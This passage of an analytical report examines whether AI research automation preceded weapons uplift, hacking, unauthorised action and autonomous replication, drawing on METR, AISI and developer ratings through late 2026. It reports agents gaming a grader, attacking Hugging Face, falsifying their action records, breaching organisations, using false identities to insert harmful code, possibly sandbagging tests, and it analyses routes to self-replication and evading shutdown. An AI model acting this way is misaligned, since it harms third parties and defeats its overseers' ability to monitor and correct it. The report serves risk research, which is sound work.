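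The 1.9 depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when the calculation included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz raises a third possibility, that Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's figures give this some support. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, about a sixth more than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index and different periods, but comparing them shows no sign of a doubling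 at OpenAI.

According to Infobae's account of the study, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026), METR acknowledged further limits. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

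### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

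After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her reading is reasonable, since the best estimate is that the pace of progress rose by a factor of about 1.9, and AI probably explains most of the increase. But the policy requires a doubling of the fastest extended pace that Anthropic had observed without much help from AI, whereas METR's baseline was the average over 19 months. If those months were unusually slow, which METR says is possible, the ratio that matters for the threshold is lower than 1.9. On this evidence, Anthropic was close to its threshold in October 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether it had crossed it.

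Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The first test, replacing all the researchers, was therefore still some way off, even if the second had been met.

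The evidence gives the following dates for T_R:

| What counts as research skill | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useful help with engineering | July 2025 or earlier | Workshop accounts in Toner and colleagues |
| Well-defined tasks under human direction | September 2026 or earlier | OpenAI's "research intern" claim |
| OpenAI's High level | Mid-November 2026 or earlier | OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra |
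| Anthropic's doubled pace of progress | About October 2026, if at all | METR's estimate of roughly two, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |
| Replacement of all researchers | Not by November 2026 | People still supply most core ideas at OpenAI, and AI mainly assists researchers at Anthropic |

### Why the signal is hard to read

The dates in the table are approximate because automation happens gradually. At OpenAI, agents' success rates rose slowly on some kinds of work and stayed low on others, and researchers moved to whatever the agents did badly. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the bottleneck. If so, a company could automate most of what its researchers did in 2024 and still have them fully occupied.

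Measures of how much difference AI makes also vary widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

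There is experimental evidence that people badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards the developers thought that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, when it had increased that time by 19 per cent. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial doesn't show how useful AI is now, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

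Nearly all of the data come from the developers. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. The argument relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey, and the public saw only summaries of these. METR saw much more in the November study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since a published explanation of the speed-up might spread it. But readers still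 have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics that would help track the automation of AI research. They treat benchmarks, and trials that compare people with AI systems, as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research. They would measure how far it has done so by tracking how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it allocates its computing power, and what share of its research spending goes on capital. They also want companies to record which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, what permissions AI systems have, and how often those systems subvert the research process.

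None of these metrics is reliable alone. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that training runs have become more expensive. Headcount and time records would help distinguish the two. Similarly, Chan and colleagues note that it is more concerning for AI systems to make a larger share of high-stakes decisions if people are also finding more defects in AI-generated research. OpenAI's two reports give figures on agent use, success rates and staff opinion, but much less information on whether people are catching the agents' mistakes, which matters more for safety than how many hours the agents work.

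The proposal would also partly address McCandlish's worry. Companies could report sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide totals. Outside groups could estimate headcount and computing power from public sources. When Toner and colleagues reported on their workshop in January 2026, information about research automation depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and the new transparency laws did not focus on it.

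Better data might not end the argument. The experts at the workshop who expected rapid automation and those who expected a plateau disagreed about how AI research works, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Both groups would expect a rise from 23 to 46 per cent on short tasks at this stage. They would disagree about whether the remaining tasks are of the same kind or much harder, and the success rate won't show who is right until agents have either mastered those tasks or stopped improving.

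The workshop also raised the possibility that AI research could speed up enormously inside companies with few visible effects outside. A mild version of this has already happened. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. Dating the signal from public models alone would therefore have placed it too late.

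## Did help with weapons come before research automation?

Help with known weapons came first, according to the developers' own ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted safeguards against it in mid-2025, and OpenAI did not release a model with a High rating for self-improvement until November 2026. OpenAI's models also reached the company's top level for hacking before they reached High for research. But neither company has said that its models can supply the expertise needed to design novel weapons, so research automation may still come before that danger.

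### The order of the decisions

| Date | Company and model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons not crossed |
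| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, but below High in self-improvement |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High in self-improvement, but below Critical in biology |

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives already expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the High rating for biology, because those models might soon help people with little scientific knowledge to make dangerous weapons.

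When OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models in 2026, it treated all of them as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but none as High in self-improvement. Its framework had covered self-improvement since April 2025, so a late start in looking for research skill doesn't explain the gap.

If T_R is November 2026, the lead time for known biological weapons is about minus 16 months. A developer that had waited for the research rating before guarding against misuse in biology would have been more than a year late. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that research skill gives early warning of dangerous abilities in general, if the dates of the ratings match when the abilities appeared and the bars for the two ratings are comparable, but both conditions are doubtful.

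### What the biology rating rests on

A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that a main obstacle for novices is learning to work in a laboratory. They lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing the work, and can't tell why an experiment has failed. OpenAI tests models on these skills with four sets of questions and compares their scores with those of human experts.

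The largest set has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI uses a threshold of 31 per cent, roughly the score needed to beat four in five of those experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 per cent. It also beat the experts' mark on questions about unpublished laboratory procedures (48 per cent against 36), but fell short on questions about errors in published procedures (41 per cent against 54).

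The remaining set has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, and the result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Safety training makes the model decline many questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its score even if it knows the answers. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which raises Astra from 63 to 90 per cent, past the threshold of 80. Those percentages imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six mistakes, so Astra was right on about 86 per cent of the questions it answered. It would probably have passed if it had answered all 60, unless the ones it refused were the hardest.

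Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, though it said further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. Two of the three tests Astra passed may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models.

The July 2025 rating was precautionary too, as were Anthropic's safeguards two months earlier. These dates mark when each company was no longer willing to assume that its models couldn't help a novice make a weapon. The models may not have been able to do so until later, perhaps much later. If they gained that ability after November 2026, or still lack it, then research skill at OpenAI's High level came first.

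### Bars of unequal height

OpenAI uses the same level names in every field but defines them by the harm a model could do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Two models rated High in different fields can therefore differ greatly in skill.

OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires meaningful help for a novice, while the one in self-improvement requires substantial help for OpenAI's own researchers, who are already experts. The tests reflect this difference. A model can pass the virology test with fewer than a third of its answers right. For self-improvement, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 41 bugs from the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The model solved 32 of them and was still below the High threshold.

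The order changes if the bar for research automation is lower. The table gives lead times in months, using the earliest and latest dates from the previous section on which models met a research bar, either according to OpenAI or in everyday use.

| Danger threshold and date | Lead from useful engineering help (July 2025 or earlier) | Lead from High in self-improvement (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
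| Known biological weapons (July 2025) | 0 or more | −16 |
| Hacking at High (February 2026) | At least +7 | −9 |
| Hacking at Critical (September 2026) | At least +14 | About −2 |
| Novel biological weapons (not by November 2026) | More than +16 | More than 0 |

The lead of "0 or more" for known biological weapons doesn't establish which came first, because Anthropic acted in May 2025 and nobody has a firm date for when AI tools became useful to research engineers. The leads for hacking look larger, but useful coding help was by then an ordinary product, so nobody could tell from it whether dangerous hacking was seven months or seven years away. The research rating that developers do treat as serious came after three of the four dangers.

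### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

An AI model can beat virologists at answering questions without giving an amateur much help in making a virus. In a randomised trial that came out in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. The main outcome was completing the work, which 5.2 per cent of those with AI did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

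This trial is better evidence about uplift than any question set, because it measures what people managed to do. It also used models from about the time OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their safeguards. If those models had turned novices into competent virologists, the trial should have detected it.

The trial would have been much less likely to detect a smaller effect. With 153 people in two nearly equal groups, the percentages correspond to four successes out of 77 and five out of 76. A simple 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet to about six in favour of AI. A trial of this size could easily have produced the same result even if AI had nearly doubled the success rate or cut it to almost nothing. Because the work was so hard that nearly everyone failed, the trial also provides little evidence about people who start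 with some training.

No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published by October 2026. Results from question-and-answer tests are mixed on how much the models have improved since. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on virology troubleshooting, the highest SecureBio had seen, but its 65.9 per cent on a broader test of knowledge about human pathogens was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

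The trial therefore doesn't settle the date of real weapons uplift. It gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models gave novices much uplift, but it provides no information about the models of late 2026. That doesn't make the early safeguards a mistake, since the possible damage justifies some false alarms. But because the July 2025 rating was a precaution rather than a measurement of uplift, it can't prove that dangerous help came before research automation.

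### Known weapons and novel ones

In 2025, OpenAI already treated the distinction between copying a known weapon and designing a new one as important. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that June that he expected models to reach the High capability level soon, but that they were not yet creating entirely new biological threats.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. For known weapons, the model must significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. For novel weapons, it must replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from top programmes. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world to design and deploy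 a new weapon. The harm would have to be comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19.

OpenAI's Critical level in biology is similar. A model reaches it by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole engineering process without human involvement.

The findings on novel weapons are less alarming than those on known ones, though not reassuring. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but said that without its safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This help would not replace a scarce specialist, but well-resourced teams are the kind that could make the most use of it.

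OpenAI's tests for the Critical level ask a model to predict the results of real biological experiments, most of them unpublished. To keep refusals from hiding what the model can do, OpenAI also ran them on a version without the usual training to refuse. These are the best scores that GPT-6 Astra or that version achieved:

| What the model has to predict | Best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
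| How small changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will arise as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, some by a wide margin. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting which virus shells assemble (0.528 against 0.529) and which cells the coronaviruses enter (0.45 against 0.43). It improved more on protein function (0.40 against 0.30). Astra was also meaningfully better than Sol at debugging OpenAI's research.

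The thresholds are rough. OpenAI says it found most of them difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also deliberately harmless stand-ins. A model that predicts mutations badly could still suggest a dangerous idea to an expert, and one that predicts them well could be no help with the rest of the project.

### Could research automation still come before novel weapons?

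Help with weapons came before research automation at OpenAI's High level. But GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement while OpenAI still rated it below Critical in biology. High in self-improvement therefore comes before Critical in biology, though nobody can say how far ahead.

The gap may be short, because the evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra conflicts. Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that OpenAI's own tests showed slight progress at the Critical level, and that two leading experts found the model weak at thinking up threats. SecureBio saw gains on some tests and losses on others, but another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. He thinks it probably doesn't belong at Critical, but he isn't confident.

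If he is right that the model held back, the lead could be zero. The suspicion has some basis. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to do so, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra also improved sharply on at least one test of research skill, so it would have had to hold back in biology but not in AI research. Safety training that discourages help with dangerous biology might explain the difference in results, but so might a lack of progress in biology.

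General scientific skill did improve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by nine percentage points on a benchmark of scientific work done at a computer and set a new high on one that involves interpreting real biological data. These are the developer's own claims, and neither benchmark is about weapons, but they make it harder to believe that the model learned nothing useful for biology.

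There is good reason to expect AI to become skilled at AI research before it can help create novel weapons. OpenAI lists the main obstacles to creating such weapons as creative ideas, novel design, help with laboratory work, help with operations and the automation of laboratories. Even a system that was good at ideas and design would need a real laboratory to find out whether a design worked, while AI research doesn't require one.

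Skill at AI research may also help directly with biological design, because biologists now use specialised AI models for it. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an agent can rebuild such models from published papers. A version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83 per cent of the published performance, up from 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. If this kind of machine learning research becomes a major route to new weapons, research skill will be a true precursor of the danger, and the remaining delay between the two will depend on laboratory work.

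The threshold for novel weapons probably falls after OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, but it may well fall before full research automation. Both companies set their thresholds for novel weapons at help for capable people, who can do the laboratory work and correct the model's mistakes. An AI system that replaced every researcher at an AI company would have far fewer people to correct its mistakes. AI could therefore fill a missing specialist's place on a weapons team while people were still choosing the direction of AI research.

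So far, the findings on novel weapons are consistent with Karnofsky's claim that AI would become good at AI research before other kinds of research.

### Hacking

Hacking is the dangerous capability most similar to AI research. Both involve coding skill and fast feedback, so they should develop at about the same time. OpenAI's ratings fit this fairly well. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, about two and a half months before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for self-improvement.

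A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from supervised tests in which GPT-6 Astra tried to attack real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts watched for safety but gave the model no ideas or directions. It took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser, though the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found several unknown flaws in the core of an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours.

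In a broader comparison by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

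The September date therefore depends on how one interprets OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires hardened targets. OpenAI's experts counted the browser and the operating system as hardened, but by Irregular's stricter standard the model had not reached Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the same limit and that Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. By Irregular's standard, High in self-improvement came before Critical in cybersecurity.

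OpenAI's rating for hacking was at least less tentative than the one for biology. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, but by September it had concluded that the model had them. OpenAI's agents also caused real damage when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

Some benchmark scores are less impressive than they look. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on one public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorised from public records. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra gained full control in 31.5 per cent of attempts on this version, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5 per cent.

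Outside testers were less certain that GPT-6.2 Astra was an advance. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, placed it at the frontier for hacking. Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. These findings are compatible, since a model can be at the frontier without advancing it. Together they suggest hacking ability grew less between September and November than OpenAI's new test implies. OpenAI raised its rating for research skill by one level during those months.

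GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that came out with GPT-6.2 Astra, is the best evidence that dangerous hacking doesn't depend on advanced research skill. It gained full control in 50.5 per cent of attempts on OpenAI's new test, only three points behind Astra. OpenAI rates it Critical in cybersecurity but below High in self-improvement. A developer that used the research rating to decide when to guard against hacking would have released Sol without the safeguards it needed.

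## Did autonomous survival and unauthorised action come before research automation?

Unauthorised action came before research automation. By July 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of real organisations without permission, about four months before OpenAI released a model with a High rating for self-improvement. Autonomous survival may not have happened yet, since nobody has reported an AI system that kept itself running after its operators switched it off. The two dangers need separate dates because an agent can exceed its authority without being able to survive on its own.

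### What a system needs in order to survive

In 2024, METR analysed the danger of autonomous survival under the name "rogue replication". It considered AI agents that obtain a copy of a model, pay for computers with earned or stolen money, and multiply while people try to shut them down. Research engineering gives practice in some parts of this but not others.

| Part of autonomous survival | What research engineering teaches | What it doesn't teach |
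|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a copy of the model | Handling and moving large model files | Getting past the security around them |
| Obtaining computers and money | Choosing and setting up suitable machines | Earning or stealing money, passing identity checks |
| Staying running | Installing models, managing many machines, recovering from crashes | Doing so on machines whose owners may cut off access |
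| Avoiding shutdown | Very little | Hiding from administrators and getting away in time |

An agent could pay a company for access to a model instead of running its own copy, but the company could then shut the agent down by closing the account.

Survival is easier inside an AI company, where the model and the computers are already in place and agents have permission to use many of the machines. Agents running on a company's own machines without its permission are sometimes called a rogue deployment. METR examined this risk in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, using internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. In *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*,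 Vermes quotes a passage in which METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. A company that gives more of its research to agents also has to give them more access to its computers. Research automation could therefore make a rogue deployment easier even if the agents' skills stayed the same.

### What the replication tests measure

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released *RepliBench*, which tests the separate abilities an AI model would need to survive on its own. Its 20 evaluations, made up of 65 tasks, cover obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, which includes both staying running and evading human control. In one evaluation, an agent has to create a working copy of itself that can then do the same. AISI ran all the tasks in an isolated environment and, where possible,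 simulated outside services such as payment processors.

None of the seven models that AISI tested could do all the tasks. The best one scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. These scores are more generous than they look, because they count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

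1 − (1 − p)^10.

This passes 50 per cent once p reaches about 7 per cent. A model could therefore do well on RepliBench while failing more than nine in ten attempts. Such frequent failure matters a great deal when an agent is trying to hide, though it may not when the agent is filling in a form on a website.

The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at an identity check. They also struggled to get past realistic security protecting a model's weights and to set up agents that would keep running. Some failures may have had little to do with ability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or noticed that the setting was simulated and refused to continue.

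Performance has risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour also rose, from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent in mid-2025. Both rates rose over roughly the same period, but they come from different tests, so they can't be used to tell which ability was ahead.

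The pattern of failures suggests a closer connection between survival and research automation. In 2025 models were worst at setting up copies of themselves on new computers and keeping access to those computers. Apart from evading people, this is mostly engineering, and some of it resembles work that AI companies want to automate. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks in one related area, writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's code has to serve millions of people efficiently, so it is much harder to write than the code an agent would need to run one copy of itself with ready-made software. Even so, if companies train agents to do this work reliably, they will also remove one of the main obstacles to autonomous survival.

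*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) goes further than RepliBench by combining hacking with copying, and claims that current models can do both. In its default setup, however, the agent already has the model's weights on its own machine and is told to copy them. This setup doesn't test whether the agent could steal the weights from a well-defended company, or whether it would copy itself without being asked.

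*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to avoiding shutdown. Agents have to keep a service available while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down to free up computers. The test measures whether the agents copy themselves in response. An agent that does may only be doing its assigned job in the most obvious way, so the result would need careful interpretation.

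### What simulated tasks leave out

In a real attempt at survival, an agent would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. Suppose there are four stages, success at one doesn't affect the next, and an agent succeeds at each 60 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6^4, or about 13 per cent. If it instead succeeds at the first two stages 90 per cent of the time and at the last two 30 per cent, its average is still 60 per cent, but its chance of completing all four is about 7 per cent. The second pattern is closer to what AISI found, so the headline rate of 60 per cent probably overstates how close agents were to surviving on their own.

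Large numbers of agents could change this. If ten agents each had an independent 7 per cent chance of surviving, there would be about an even chance that at least one did. In practice their chances wouldn't be independent, because a defender who caught one would look for the others.

Like most evaluations, RepliBench is better at ruling out an ability than at confirming it, and AISI doesn't claim that a model that passed every part could replicate itself. In 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly judged in February that current systems could not combine the abilities needed to escape human control over long periods in the real world.

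*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might help a system escape control. Three of the paper's authors independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory. They classed the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative", the lowest grade, because the only two studies they included had conflicting results. No study of any property got a high rating for applying to the real world. Responsible researchers may never be able to get a high rating for studies of the most dangerous abilities, because the only fully realistic test of whether a system can survive on the internet would be to release it there.

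The review covers systems only up to mid-2025. A year later, agents supplied some real-world evidence that nobody had planned to collect.

### Hugging Face

The largest known incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, to test their hacking skill on a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion.

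The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that someone had mistakenly made impossible. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers that would count as proof of success, but they believed the grading program would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. Hundreds of agents then began looking for ways to deceive the grader, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

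This is strong evidence of dangerous agency. The agents pursued a goal over several days, divided up the work and recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some also found ways to falsify parts of OpenAI's record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained such falsifications, all small.

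METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read most of the records. But METR saw more than a thousand complete ones. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version, but except where METR notes otherwise in its report, it removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, and that its agents had also got into other outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were responsible.

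### Anthropic's disclosure and the British tests

Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

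AISI had its own incident in the same week. Its *Incident Report*, dated 4 August, describes a cybersecurity challenge run 122 times with several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. In ten of the runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Working out how much more often Mythos 5 misbehaved would require knowing how many runs each model had.

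In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to persuade the volunteers who ran it. When one of them refused, the agent came back under another identity. Agents also left public messages inviting other agents to continue their work, and some later agents followed the instructions.

The conditions of the test explain part of this. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, the agents had not been "explicitly told" what they were forbidden to do online. AISI can't say whether they knew they were dealing with real people. Difficult tasks may also have pushed them towards unusual methods. But some agents chose a harmful method straight away, even when they had instructions for solving the challenge as intended. The evidence about disposition is stronger in the Hugging Face case, because the agents' reasoning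 there showed that they knew they were exceeding their task.

AISI then tested this behaviour deliberately in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It used other AI models to simulate the whole setting, so that nothing an agent did could affect anyone. It tested Astra before its public release, with the filters that normally block hacking turned off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). These rates are for models running without filters, so ordinary users would presumably see much lower ones.

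### Has any agent survived on its own?

The agents at Hugging Face had some of what autonomous survival requires: access to computers OpenAI had not given them, ways of communicating, and experience of hiding their actions. They also worked together over several days in a real environment, which weakens the February judgement that such a combination was beyond current systems.

Even so, there is no evidence that any of them kept running after the test. They were using models that OpenAI ran, and METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the internal model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. In the British incident, agents were active for up to three days before AISI noticed, but it contained them within about an hour of noticing. Messages they left allowed later agents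 to continue their work, but each new agent ran only because AISI had started it.

The evidence can't completely rule out that an agent survived unnoticed. METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, and its data left out a small part of the agents' activity. A system good at hiding would also be the least likely to appear in an incident report. But to survive without OpenAI, an agent would have needed either a stolen copy of a very large model and the computers to run it, or a different model to run on. Neither METR nor AISI reports that this happened.

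There is also little evidence that the agents wanted to survive. At Hugging Face they were trying to pass a test, and some put their own success at risk for the group. By late 2025, AISI had found no sign of models trying to replicate without being told to. An agent can cause damage without wanting to survive, but it would probably need some reason to do the long and difficult work of keeping itself running.

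### The order so far

If research automation means OpenAI's High level, it came after the first break-ins by unauthorised agents. GPT-6.2 Astra publicly reached that level in November 2026, about seven months after Anthropic's April cases and four months after the Hugging Face case. If research automation means useful engineering help, which AI systems could provide by July 2025, it came at least nine months before the break-ins. As with the ratings for hacking, the lower bar reverses the order but gives no usable warning.

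A model did not have to reach High in self-improvement before it acted beyond its authority. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High, but Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack and was responsible for two of the actions that AISI recorded. The internal model in the Hugging Face attack is a less clear case. OpenAI describes it as highly capable and the main driver of the attack, but no self-improvement rating for it is public, so it may already have been at High.

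Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce its automated research intern until September. That month OpenAI also wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A developer that waited for either High or full automation before worrying about disobedient agents would have been warned too late.

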